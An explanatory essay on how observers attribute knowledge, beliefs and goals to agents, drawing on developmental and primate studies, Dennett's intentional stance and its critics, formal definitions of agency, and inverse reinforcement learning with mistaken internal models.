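The advantage of knowledge tracking depends on how often agents are wrong. Quillien and Taylor-Davies found this advantage most often when unseen moves were rare and agents had a low or moderate chance of seeing the hiding. If the agent instead sees the hiding 80 per cent of the time and someone moves the item half the time, an observer who perfectly tracks whether she knows where it is gets only 38 per cent of the possible improvement, because she so often acts on an out-of-date belief.

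Knowledge tracking also depends on the observer getting the item's location without using any capacity. In a control version, Quillien and Taylor-Davies made the observer use capacity on the location, as he does on everything else, and knowledge tracking disappeared. This is probably because the tag "she knows" is useful only alongside a location, and if the observer has to use capacity on a location, he may as well use it on the one the agent has in mind. Observers with limited capacity now predicted the right box for an agent with a false belief, though less confidently than an ideal observer would. The low-capacity observer did exactly as well with false beliefs as with knowledge.

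So in this model, the observer struggles with false beliefs because he has an easier method that works nearly everywhere else, not because they are inherently harder to represent. If Bob wants to eat some cheese, he plausibly gets its location without extra effort. That is less plausible for facts that matter only to Alice, such as where she left her gloves, so the model gives him less reason to rely on knowledge tracking for them.

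The label "ignorant" can also be too coarse. Alice might not know whether the cheese is on the left or the right but be sure that it isn't down a third path. A knowledge tracker who treats her as ignorant will think she might take any of the three. Quillien and Taylor-Davies acknowledge that it may be worth tracking ignorance in more detail when ignorant agents don't choose at random.

The same records can help an observer learn about the world. Quillien and Taylor-Davies gave their observers the reverse task, inferring the item's location from the box the agent chose. The observers knew whether she had seen the item being hidden and whether anyone had moved it afterwards. The observer with a capacity of 0.5 came close to the ideal answers, even though his record was the best one for predicting choices. He learned from knowledgeable agents and mostly disregarded the choices of agents who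 were ignorant or whose information was out of date.

But a record of beliefs can help here too. In another of their examples, an agent thinks that valuable items are red and worthless ones blue, but she may have this the wrong way round. She sees which box each item goes into, and the observer doesn't. If the observer knows that she is wrong about the colours and sees her walk to one box, he should go to the other.

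### Children

Most children start to pass false-belief tasks at about four. At three, many can already use whether someone has looked inside a closed container to say whether she knows what is in it. Phillips and colleagues report that studies have found the same order among deaf children, children with autism and children in several non-Western cultures. This fits a model in which tracking knowledge takes less effort than tracking beliefs, but children might also find questions about false beliefs harder for other reasons, such as the wording.

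Accidentally true beliefs are a more revealing test, because a child who just says where the object is will get the answer right. In one study, children heard about a boy called Maxi, whose mother had put his chocolate in the red cupboard. While he was out, his sister took it, ate some, considered putting it in the green cupboard, and put it back in the red one. Children aged 4 to 6 failed to predict where Maxi would look, but had no such difficulty with a closely matched story in which he knew where the chocolate was. Researchers disagree about whether these failures show that children don't represent beliefs or only that the task confuses them.

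The model predicts this failure but doesn't fully explain it, because many children of this age pass false-belief tasks, and in the model an observer who handles false beliefs well also handles accidentally true ones. These children might be using a simple rule that people who don't know where something is will look in the wrong place. With two cupboards, that rule gives the right answer for a false belief but the wrong answer for Maxi. Studies have disagreed about whether young children follow it.

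Younger children don't match the model well either. Those who fail the Sally task typically predict that she will look where the ball really is. The observer with a capacity of 0.5 leans only slightly towards the true location, and Quillien and Taylor-Davies concede that this lean is probably too small to account for the children's answers. The zero-capacity observer leans further, but unlike young children, it makes the same prediction for ignorant and knowledgeable agents. Quillien and Taylor-Davies explain that a strong lean isn't worthwhile in their simulations, where ignorance is common and ignorant agents often go elsewhere.

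### Monkeys and apes

Rhesus monkeys behave more like the observer with a capacity of 0.5. In a study that Phillips and colleagues describe, monkeys watched a person see an object go into one of two boxes. They looked longer when the person then reached into the wrong box, which suggests that they had expected her to choose the right one. When the object moved to the other box while she was looking away, they looked equally long whichever box she reached into. A weak measure is a less likely explanation for the equal looking times, because the same measure had detected an expectation when the person knew where the object was. In more recent work that Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite, primates were equally surprised by every outcome of a false-belief task, including a reach into a box that had never held the object.

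Chimpanzees show a similar pattern when they compete for food. In a 2008 experiment by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, a chimpanzee could try for high-quality food that a competitor might also want. It was more likely to try if, without the competitor seeing, someone had either moved the food or taken it out and put it back in the same container. In the second case, the competitor still had a true belief about where the food was, so the chimpanzees treated an accidentally true belief like a false one, as a knowledge tracker would.

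Apes can also learn from someone who knows more than they do. In another experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos couldn't see which of two containers held food, but they could see that a human competitor had seen where it was. The containers then swapped places while both the apes and the competitor watched. When the competitor reached for one, the apes tended to choose it too. When the containers swapped while the competitor wasn't looking, the apes should have chosen the one the competitor didn't reach for, but they failed to work this out, although five-year-old children could.

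### Disputed successes

Some experiments suggest that infants and apes can represent false beliefs. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported looking-time evidence of this in 15-month-olds, and others have reported it at similar or younger ages. Phillips and colleagues list several attempts, all published in 2018, that failed to repeat or extend key findings. There are also explanations of the original results that don't involve beliefs. By contrast, Phillips and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that, from at least six months of age, infants take account of what others know. For instance, if someone reaches for one of two objects, six-month-olds usually expect her to choose it again, but not if she couldn't see the other object the first time.

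The evidence about apes is mixed too. Krupenye and colleagues reported in 2016 that great apes anticipate that others will act on false beliefs, and two later sets of experiments partly supported this. Critics suggested simpler explanations, and some doubted that tracking where subjects look in advance reliably measures theory of mind, even in humans. Padberg, Hanus and Haun reported in 2025 that another individual's conflicting belief influences great apes. Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite this study but still describe the interpretation of the infant and ape successes as debated.

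Quillien and Taylor-Davies's model could explain either outcome. They suggest that apes pass more often than monkeys because apes have more capacity to process information, and that an individual may track beliefs on some occasions and only knowledge on others. That is plausible, but it makes the model harder to refute, because researchers can explain a success by more capacity and a failure by less. To test the model properly, researchers would need to measure capacity separately. Quillien and Taylor-Davies propose comparing related species to see whether those with more capacity show more signs of belief tracking.

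### Adults

Adults can work out what someone mistakenly expects, as they did with the student who walked past one food truck hoping to find another, but this seems to take effort. In an experiment by Dungan and Saxe, adults did a distracting task while watching videos of someone looking for an object. They made systematic errors about where she would look when she had a false belief, but not when she knew where the object was.

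Adults are also quicker to judge what someone knows than what she thinks. Phillips and colleagues report this for both "yes" and "no" answers, and also in French, where the word for "think" is more common than the word for "know", so word frequency alone doesn't explain the difference. This counts against the idea that people first work out what someone believes and then check whether the belief amounts to knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what people do when nobody asks them a question. People may also hesitate over "thinks" because saying that someone "thinks" something often suggests she might be wrong.

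In *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, Westra (2021) accepts that attributing knowledge is faster and more automatic than attributing belief, but objects that Phillips and colleagues don't explain why. Nagel (2020) similarly asks how attributing knowledge differs from attributing a true belief. One possible answer, from Quillien and Taylor-Davies's model, is that tagging a fact takes less capacity than storing it a second time. They suggest that adults may work like the model's high-capacity observers, tracking knowledge by default and recording a belief only when they need it to predict what someone will do.

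## What belief attribution adds to prediction

Keeping a record of Alice's beliefs takes effort, so Bob should do it only if it helps him predict what she does. Dennett's account of the intentional stance is the best-known argument that it helps. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer reasons from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, he assumes that the thing will do what its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though this method fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, he treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

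### Dennett's procedure

To take the intentional stance towards Alice, Bob works out which beliefs she ought to have, given her place in the world and her purposes, and then which desires she ought to have. He then predicts that she will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

Dennett's main rule for beliefs is to credit an agent with all the truths that matter to her interests and that her experience has made available. If Alice has stood at the junction with the cheese in plain view, she believes it is there. She probably has no belief about the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the last room she was in, although she could have counted them. People allow few exceptions. A man who watched somebody load a gun will have trouble convincing anyone that he didn't know it was loaded.

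The rule refers to the agent's interests, so Bob can't really work out her beliefs until he has some idea of her desires. This isn't a problem in the cheese example, because he knows her goal from the start.

The rule also leaves out false beliefs. Dennett thinks each one needs a special story, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones wasn't trying to deceive him. Dennett guesses that the main rule covers more than nine-tenths of what anyone believes, though he doubts that anyone could agree on how to count beliefs.

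With Dennett's procedure, Bob infers Alice's beliefs from her situation and then predicts what she will do. In the cheese inference, he works backward to a belief from a desire he already knows and an act he has already seen. The two methods complement each other, since Bob can use the procedure to form a prior about Alice's beliefs and then correct it after seeing her act.

Suppose Bob saw Alice standing where the cheese on the left was visible. Following Dennett's rule, he gives a probability of 0.95 to the earlier left hypothesis, that her credence in "left" is 0.9, and 0.05 to the right hypothesis. When she then turns right, his probability for the left hypothesis falls to 0.63, assuming equal corridors and a precision of 3. If someone calls her back and she turns right again, it falls to 0.14. Bob then needs a special story to explain why she believes the cheese is on the right. Perhaps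 the light was poor, or someone told her that the cheese she saw was plastic and the real piece was on the right.

After the correction, Bob expects a left turn next time with probability 0.20. An observer who still attributed to Alice the beliefs she ought to have would expect one with probability 0.88. Dennett could accept this. He holds that only the success of the predictions can confirm that a belief exists, so two failed predictions in a row are a good reason to revise the attributed beliefs.

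### Twelve rules or seven links

Bob might try to predict Alice's actions without attributing beliefs to her, by learning rules such as "if Alice smells cheese on the left, she goes left". Suppose she can learn that there is cheese on the left in three ways, by seeing it, smelling it or hearing about it from a friend. She might then do any of four things: walk left, send her brother left, bet on the left, or block the left-hand passage so that nobody else gets there first. Bob needs 3 × 4 = 12 rules, one for each pairing.

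If the observer attributes a belief to the agent, he needs only seven links, three from the ways of learning to the belief and four from the belief to the acts. The belief serves as an *intermediate variable* that the observer places between what happens to the agent and what she does.

With ten ways of learning and ten acts, connecting each way to each act directly takes 100 rules, while connecting them through a belief takes 20 links. With two of each, both methods need four connections, and with one of each, a single rule replaces two links. A thermostat is roughly like this last case. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. That description works, but a rule connecting the temperature to the switch works just as well and is shorter.

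Alice might also get several kinds of evidence together, such as smelling the cheese and hearing about it. Three kinds of evidence can occur in seven combinations, so an observer who uses rules may need 7 × 4 = 28 of them. If the pieces of evidence are independent, Bob still needs only his seven links, because each piece changes Alice's credence by its own amount and only the resulting credence affects what she does. If she loses her appetite for cheese, all the rules may fail, but the three links from evidence to belief still hold.

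Counting links is a rough measure, because an observer can be wrong about how strong each one is. But the two approaches also make different predictions. Suppose Alice's belief is all-or-nothing, and evidence affects her acts only through it. If seeing the cheese makes her 40 percentage points more likely to walk left, and smelling it makes her 20 points more likely to, then smelling it should have half the effect of seeing it on everything else she does. So if seeing it makes her 30 points more likely to bet on the left, smelling it should make her 15 points more likely to. Twelve separate rules would allow any figure. (If her belief comes in degrees, the proportions needn't hold exactly, but the stronger evidence should normally have the larger effect on every act.)

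This restriction makes the belief useful because it lets Bob learn something about how Alice will bet from watching how she walks. The restriction can also mislead him. If the smell makes Alice hungrier as well as better informed, it will affect her walking more than her betting, and an observer with 12 separate rules and plenty of data will predict her better than Bob does.

### Rules about behaviour

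The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and colleagues have argued that rules about behaviour could explain much of the evidence that chimpanzees understand other minds. Before a chimpanzee can infer that a rival knows where some food is, it has to notice something observable, such as that the rival was facing the food when somebody put it down. But a rule such as "rivals go for food they have faced" gives the same prediction from that observation without the inference about knowledge. On this argument, predicting the rival's behaviour correctly doesn't show that the chimpanzee attributes knowledge to the rival.

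The argument applies to Bob as well, since everything he knows about Alice's beliefs also rests on things he could observe.

Andrew Whiten, who studies primate behaviour, replied in the 1990s with the argument from intermediate variables. Psychologists had earlier applied it to thirst in rats, where several causes, such as dry food and hours without water, each have several effects. Whiten proposed that if an animal treats many different cues as equivalent and uses them to predict many different acts, the simpler explanation is that it recognises a single state behind them.

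A model's simplicity alone is a weak reason to believe it, and the philosopher Elliott Sober asked when simplicity should count. In a 1998 paper on "black box inference", he proposed a way to test a model with an intermediate variable against one without, using only the observed causes and effects. The proportions in Alice's walking and betting illustrate how two such models can disagree. Sober has also connected this kind of simplicity with statistics, where a model with fewer adjustable parameters is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

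These replies can show that an observer uses some intermediate variable, but not that the variable stands for a mental state. Povinelli could say that a chimpanzee groups many cues into a category like "has been facing the food" and predicts behavior from that. Both sides would then agree that an intermediate variable links the cues to the prediction, but disagree about whether it stands for a mental state.

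To tell whether an observer attributes beliefs or only follows rules about behaviour, an experimenter has to put him in a situation his rules don't cover. Cecilia Heyes proposed one in 1998, and Povinelli has endorsed a version of it. Bob tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike from outside except for their colour, and finds that he can see through the red pair but not the blue pair. He has never watched anyone else wear either. Then Alice puts on the blue pair, and someone moves the cheese in front of her. If Bob expects her to go to its old place, he must have used his own experience of not being able to see, because he can't be relying on how people in blue goggles have behaved before.

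In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a result of this kind with great apes. The apes became familiar with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance, though some of them had found that they could see through it up close. They then watched a person go behind such a barrier while an object moved. The apes who knew the barrier as opaque tended to look towards the place where the person had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there. A sceptic can still say that the apes had learned only a rule that the barrier blocks lines of sight. But they would have to apply a rule learned from their own experience to another individual's behaviour, which is much closer to attributing a mental state than the rule about facing food was.

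The label "belief" matters less to Bob than it does in the debate about apes. If a single variable summarises what Alice has seen, smelled and heard, and Bob can use it to predict everything she does about the cheese, his predictions are the same whether or not a psychologist would call that variable a belief.

### The observer who knows all the physics

An observer who knew the position of every particle in Alice and in the maze, and could calculate what they would all do next, could predict each of her steps without considering what she thinks. So it may seem that attributing beliefs to her helps only observers who know less.

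Dennett discusses this objection using imaginary Martians, to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to us. A Martian competes with a human to predict what will happen after a woman answers the telephone. Her husband tells her that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the paths of a vast number of particles. If he doesn't know about the intentional stance, he will find the human's success miraculous.

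Dennett argues that the Martian has missed something real. The husband could have taken another road, or a taxi, and the particles would have moved differently, but he would still have arrived with the wine. The Martian could predict each case separately, but he would see what they have in common only if he noticed that the husband wanted to bring wine and knew where to buy it.

In a later essay, "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description may contain some errors if it is short enough to make up for them.

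Suppose Alice makes 100 two-way turns in a maze. Listing them takes 100 bits. An observer who knows the layout can instead describe her as heading for the place where she thinks the cheese is, with a wrong turn one time in 20. He needs 2 bits to specify which of four places she has in mind and about 29 bits to record the wrong turns, or 31 in all. If she is mistaken about where the cheese is and he uses its true location, her turns may match his description no better than chance, and he saves nothing. In that case he needs both her belief and her goal to find the shorter description.

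This answers the claim that beliefs are unreal, but the objection about prediction partly stands. An observer with complete information and unlimited computing power can predict Alice's behavior without attributing beliefs to her, and "Real Patterns" gives him no reason to attribute them except to understand what he is predicting. Real observers lack most of the physical facts, and couldn't calculate her behavior from them even if they had them all.

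Demski's ants are a more ordinary case. He knows the mechanism but finds it easier to reason from their goal. Commenting on his post, Kosoy made the general point that the same system can look like an agent to an observer with little computing power but not to one with plenty. Kosoy also pointed out that the theory behind this gives an agent a prior as well as a utility function, so an observer can attribute beliefs even to the well-informed Alice.

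*Relative abstracted agency*, a post that draws on Kosoy's theory, is about how useful it is to approximate part of the world as an agent, relative to a modeller who wants accurate predictions but has limited computing power and partial information. On this view, Alice might be an agent for Bob and a mechanism for a Martian. But whether Bob predicts her better by attributing beliefs to her is still a matter of fact, given what he knows and how much he can compute. Dennett similarly calls belief an objective phenomenon that an observer can detect only by adopting a certain strategy.

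### Agents who reason badly

Dennett starts by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption downwards as circumstances require. Stephen Stich, one of his main critics, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) complains of an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality" and proposes a "derationalized" version of the idea. People often reason badly, yet we still explain what they do by what they believe. This is hard to explain if an agent's beliefs are by definition the ones it ought to have.

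Dennett's reply, "Making Sense of Ourselves", discusses a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back 11 cents. Perhaps he thinks that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or perhaps he miscounted. Dennett argues that there may be no fact about exactly which false belief he has, because any of them would fit what he did and none would fit everything else he knows. We can still predict how he will react when somebody points out the mistake, by assuming that he is mostly rational.

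That seems right about the boy, whose mistake may never recur, but less so about mistakes that follow a pattern. When Alice remembered that the cheese is usually on the right, smelling it on the left should have raised her credence in "left" only to 0.5. But people often give too little weight to what they already knew. If she ignores it completely, her credence rises to 0.8, and at a precision of 3 she turns left 86 per cent of the time. An observer who attributes to her the credence she ought to have will expect her to turn left only half the time.

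Bob can predict Alice well if he knows about this habit, because he can calculate the credence she will actually reach and put it into the same choice rule. So belief attribution doesn't require Alice to be perfectly rational, but Bob does need some account of how she forms beliefs, and he may have to learn it from her past mistakes. He can't replace this account by assuming that she chooses more randomly. Lowering the precision in the choice rule allows for random slips, but Bob would still predict 50 per cent, because he would still think that she had no preference between the two sides.

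An observer can also attribute beliefs without assuming ideal reasoning, by asking what he would believe in the agent's place. Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* mentions Dennett's distinction between this method and attributing the beliefs the agent ought to have. The observer can get the right answer about someone who shares his bad reasoning habits, but he will do worse with a child or a foreigner, and he will never notice an error he would make himself.

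Stich also objects to Dennett's willingness to say nothing about what goes on inside an agent. He takes up Dennett's example of a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth, who works in the same way as Mary, and Sally, who uses a different program that produces the same actions. From the intentional stance all three have the same beliefs, and Bob can predict what each will do equally well. But Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's. Bob can't predict from Mary's beliefs alone how long she will hesitate at the junction, or what kind of slip she will make when tired.

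### Too many beliefs

Assuming perfect rationality also brings back logical omniscience. Jago points out that by this standard, any student who wants to answer truthfully should do very well in a first-year logic exam, and anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic believes all of its theorems. But real students make mistakes, and mathematicians can be surprised by what they prove. Jago's principle is that we shouldn't attribute a belief to someone whose cognitive limits would prevent her from assenting to it.

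Dennett saw the difficulty but thought it caused little trouble in practice, because the observer only has to check that an agent is rational enough to draw the implications that matter to her next action, not list everything her beliefs imply. In the corridor this is enough, because "the cheese is on the left, so I should go left" takes one step. It doesn't help in a large maze, where Alice may have a map and still be unable to work out the first turn. If Bob can't work it out either, he can't say which belief an ideally rational Alice would have.

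Jago asks how Bob should revise downwards and finds no satisfactory method. One option uses the logician Jaakko Hintikka's measure of logical competence, which is how deeply a person can follow nested phrases like "for every x there is some y". A person of limited competence can then miss the contradiction in a complicated sentence, but she still believes every logical truth that contains no such phrases, however long it is. Another option is to remove the beliefs that need the most steps of reasoning to support them. Jago thinks both fail because nobody is equally competent in every field. A mathematician who has spent months on a theorem will believe intricate things about it but miss something simpler in another field.

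Bob therefore starts with what Alice has said she believes or shown through her actions, then adds the everyday facts she has directly experienced. Next he adds conclusions she could reach from these, one step of reasoning at a time, and stops at the smallest number of steps that explains what she does. Jago's example is a woman who sees black clouds, thinks they mean rain and wants to stay dry. We can explain why she takes an umbrella without supposing that she could settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

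The same method works on the maze. If Alice reliably chooses well when the plan requires up to three steps of reasoning, but does no better than chance when it requires five, Bob can infer that her limit is three or four steps. He can then predict that she won't know which way to turn first in a maze that requires ten.

A single limit on the number of steps has the weakness Jago found in the other methods, since Alice may reason further about mazes than about footwear. He deals with this by counting only conclusions relevant to the behaviour in question. He also accepts the odd consequence that Bob may have to say Alice believes one thing and believes that it implies a second, but doesn't believe the second because it lies one step beyond the limit. Jago compares this with drawing a line between red and orange, where any exact boundary is a little artificial.

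Building upwards seems better for a bounded observer. He has to work out only as much as he thinks Alice has, and he can test the number of steps by giving her a slightly harder maze.

### Which systems have beliefs and goals

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems an observer can describe in terms of beliefs and goals. Their theory is inspired by Dennett, but they don't claim it captures everything he meant.

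They describe a system by its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of sensor inputs. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations it never meets. He imagines an environment that responds to each action with a new input and a success-or-failure signal that the system can't see. If the system's policy maximizes the probability of at least one success there, the observer may attribute that environment to the system. The imagined environment, which needn't resemble the real one, contains both what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it is supposedly trying to achieve.

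On this definition, every system has an interpretation. An observer can always imagine an environment in which success never occurs, whatever the system does. Every policy is optimal there, because none does better than any other. This interpretation is trivial because it fits any behaviour, so it doesn't help the observer predict what the system will do.

A stricter test is whether there is an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system passes if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history. A system that sometimes acts at random can't pass, because its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal then so is each of them. For a deterministic system, the observer can always imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour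 makes success permanently impossible.

A clockwork mouse that always turns left passes the test because it acts as if it believed that a single right turn would put the cheese permanently out of reach. McGregor and colleagues see this as a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour alone, and they doubt that attributing such a belief would ever be useful.

Even if Bob is sure that the mouse wants cheese, he can explain anything it does by attributing to it a strange enough belief about where cheese comes from. He needs a prior that makes strange beliefs improbable. One source of such a prior is Dennett's rule about what an agent could have learned from its experience.

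### When the beliefs update

If Bob attributes beliefs to Alice now, he may also want to work out what she will believe later. McGregor and colleagues show that if Alice has no cognitive limits, he can always do this by updating the beliefs he attributed to her on what she sees and on the assumption that she hasn't yet succeeded, even if she has.

Here is a concrete version of their abstract example. Alice wants at least one piece of cheese delivered to her house. She pulls a lever that sends a piece there with probability 0.9, and she can't tell whether it worked. If it did, there is another piece in the left-hand corridor. If it didn't, there is a piece on the right. She has time to try only one side. Going left can only get her a second piece, so her chance of having any cheese stays at 0.9. Going right guarantees that she has some. She should therefore go right, even though her credence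 that there is cheese on the left is 0.9.

An observer who forgot about the lever might conclude that she thinks the cheese is on the right. The rule of McGregor and colleagues allows this conclusion, because he updates on the assumption that the lever failed, in which case the cheese is certainly on the right. They call this *value-laden filtering* because the update depends on the goal as well as the evidence.

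The observer can also describe Alice in a second way. McGregor and colleagues prove that the observer can always replace the imagined environment with one in which success happens at most once, and then update in the ordinary Bayesian way. Under this description, Alice has a credence of 0.9 that there is cheese on the left but places no value on a second piece. Both descriptions predict the same turn, but Bob has a reason to prefer the second description because he knows that Alice wants at least one piece.

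The result can fail for agents with cognitive limits. It still holds if the agent can follow any policy within her limits up to some point in a history and then switch to any other such policy. An agent with too little memory can't always do this, because she may not know when she has reached that point. The standard example in decision theory is the absent-minded driver. In a maze version, Alice must go straight on at the first junction and turn at the second, but the junctions look identical and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She fails if she always turns or never turns. Her best policy is to turn with probability one half at each junction, which succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that no beliefs that update by value-laden filtering fit the best policy in a problem of this kind. Bob can still predict that she will turn half the time, but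 not by tracking a set of beliefs from one junction to the next.

Their theory also has the difficulty Jago raised, because it attributes the same state to someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits and to someone who believes that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. It doesn't rank the permitted interpretations either, so the mouse's dread of right turns counts as much as Alice's belief about the cheese. McGregor and colleagues suspect that an account of bounded rationality would help with the ranking.

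Kosoy has proposed a measure that does some of this work. An agent has a *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some beliefs and a goal such that every policy that serves them at least as well as the agent's own satisfies

complexity of the policy ≥ complexity of the beliefs + complexity of the goal + g

Complexity here includes the length of a program and, in one version, the time and memory needed to run it, each given a fixed weight. The mouse's imaginary environment has to contain the rule "always turn left", so it is about as complex as the mouse's behaviour, and g is close to zero. By contrast, an agent that finds cheese in thousands of different mazes may have a goal and beliefs that take a few lines to state, while any policy that does as well needs a huge store of routes or a lot of calculation. In that case, the agent's goal and beliefs are simpler to describe than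 its behaviour.

More than one set of beliefs and goals may give an agent a high score. Kosoy conjectured that if two sets both did so, the best policy for one would be almost as good when judged by the other. Kosoy later thought the formal statement of this conjecture was probably false.

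## Inverse reinforcement learning and the reverse problem

Bob has mostly known what Alice wants and inferred what she believes. Machine learning researchers usually assume instead that an agent is right about how the world works and infer what it wants, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Bob can use much of the same mathematics if he swaps the known and unknown quantities.

The method starts by describing the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of:

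- the states the world can be in, such as "Alice is at the junction" or "Alice has the cheese"
- the acts open to her in each state
- the *dynamics*, which give the probability of each next state and depend only on her present state and act, not on how she got there
- a reward for each step, which plays the part of utility
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

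Someone who has all of this can calculate the best action in every state. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has the dynamics and a record of what the agent did, and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to a paper that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. It appeals to engineers because many goals, such as scrambling an egg well, are hard to write as a formula but can be demonstrated to a robot. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

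Such an estimate depends on how well the travellers know the roads. If an observer assumes that they know every road, he will think that a driver who doesn't take a quick back road dislikes it, even if she has never heard of it.

### The empty corner

Suppose a room has cheese in its east corner and nothing in its west corner. The corners are equally far from the door, and Alice can't see into either from there. She goes west with probability 0.917. As at the T-junction, with a precision of 3 this means that going west is worth 0.8 more to her than going east, and Bob still has to explain the difference.

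With the standard method, he uses the true dynamics, under which going west leads to an empty corner and going east leads to cheese. He concludes that Alice values standing in the empty corner 0.8 more than having the cheese.

In the reverse method, Bob takes the rewards as known, with 1 for having cheese and 0 for having none. He infers Alice's *internal model*, her possibly mistaken picture of how the world works and what her actions will do. If she is sure that one of the corners has cheese, a credence of 0.9 that it is the west one explains the 0.8. Bob concludes that she is fairly confident about where the cheese is, but wrong.

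Both conclusions fit her behaviour equally well, but how Bob should help her depends on which is right. Under one, he should keep the west corner clear, and under the other, he should tell her to try the east.

### Planning with a wrong map

In that room, one choice determines what Alice gets. More often, an act matters because of the choices it makes possible later, so Bob has to consider her plans when he infers her beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gave an early general method for doing this. Other researchers had already inferred false beliefs from behaviour, for instance to find out what students playing educational games had misunderstood, but their method could only choose from a fixed list of candidate beliefs.

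The method uses three equations:

P(act | state) = exp(Q(state, act)) / [sum of exp(Q) over all the acts open in that state]

Q(state, act) = average of [reward + γ × V(next state)], weighted by how likely the agent thinks each next state is

V(state) = log [sum of exp(Q(state, act)) over all the acts open in that state]

The equation for P is the softmax choice rule, with the precision absorbed into the size of the rewards. Q is the value of an act, including everything the agent expects to follow from it, and V is the value of being in a state. The equation for Q is the *soft Bellman equation*. In the ordinary Bellman equation, a state is worth as much as the best act available there. The soft version also takes into account the other acts the agent might take.

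Suppose Alice stands in front of two doors. One leads to a pantry with two shelves, one holding cheese and the other empty. The other leads to a cellar with two empty shelves. She knows what each room is like, but not which door leads to which, and she will have time to check one shelf. Cheese is worth 3 to her (the usual 1, times a precision of 3), and there is no discounting. Then

V(pantry) = log(exp(3) + exp(0)) = 3.05

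V(cellar) = log(exp(0) + exp(0)) = 0.69

The cellar gets 0.69 although it contains nothing, because the formula adds a bonus for having more than one option. According to Rawat and Rust, economists attribute this bonus to small reasons for preferring one act to another that the agent can see but the observer can't, while computer scientists treat it as a preference for varied behaviour. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities.

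Let t be Alice's credence that the left door leads to the pantry. Going left is worth (2t − 1) × 2.36 more to her than going right. If she is certain that the pantry is on the left, she takes the left door 91 per cent of the time. If Bob sees her take it 70 times out of 100, this result is most probable if t is 0.68.

This calculation doesn't use the door Alice should have taken. To learn a system's dynamics, people normally record each action and what followed it. That would teach Bob only the true layout of the building, which he may already know. He wants to know what Alice expected to follow, and the record contains that only when she was right. Reddy and colleagues therefore fit the internal model to the agent's actions alone.

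In larger problems, solving the soft Bellman equation afresh for every possible internal model would take too long. Reddy and colleagues adjust the Q values and the internal model together, to minimise

−[sum of log P(observed act)] + (ρ/2) × [sum of (errors in the soft Bellman equation)²]

The first part is large when the observed acts are improbable. The second part, weighted by the constant ρ, is large when the Q values don't follow from the internal model and the rewards. When Alice pursues several goals, each goal has its own Q values, but all the goals share one internal model.

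The method also assumes that the internal model stays the same while Bob watches. This is unrealistic in the doors example, because Alice would see which room she was in and remember it. It is more reasonable for someone who has practised with an awkward machine and still finds it hard to control, which is the kind of case Reddy and colleagues have in mind.

### Why one known goal is not enough

If Alice only ever pursues one goal, Bob can explain anything she does by attributing a silly enough internal model to her, as he could with the clockwork mouse. For example, she might believe that every possible act leads straight to the cheese. No act would then be a mistake given her beliefs, so nothing she does could count against this hypothesis. Under the softmax rule, this model makes all her acts equally probable, so an even sillier model may fit better, in which only the acts she actually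 takes lead straight to the cheese.

Watching her pursue several goals helps because the same internal model has to fit her actions for all of them. Suppose she moves around a grid of 49 cells by pressing one of four buttons, and the target may be in any cell. If she is sure what each button does, each button can take her to only one cell from where she stands, so at most four of the targets can be a single press away. For all the others, Bob has to assume that she expects a longer route, and these routes have to be consistent with one another about what each button does in each cell.

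A rough count shows how much information Bob needs. For each target, he can observe how often she presses each button in each cell, which gives him three independent probabilities per cell, or 147 per target. A completely general internal model gives a probability for every next cell after every press in every cell, which is 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 independent numbers. Even if he watched her pursue all 49 targets, he would have only 7,203 observed probabilities from which to infer them.

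Bob can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that her internal model resembles the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues do this by allowing the agent to confuse the buttons but not to expect a move that no button could produce. Alice might think that "left" moves her up, but not that it carries her across the grid. The internal model then needs only 49 × 4 × 3 = 588 numbers, about as many as four targets could supply. (The count is only a guide. If Bob knew that she was certain about what every button did, he could manage with fewer observations.)

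### Scrambled buttons

Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users in a 7 × 7 grid, with 1,000 demonstrations for each target. Some users mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, while others mixed them up differently in different cells, so that "left" might move them down in one part of the grid and right in another. The users otherwise planned well. Because the researchers had created the confusion, they could compare the internal models their method inferred with the true ones.

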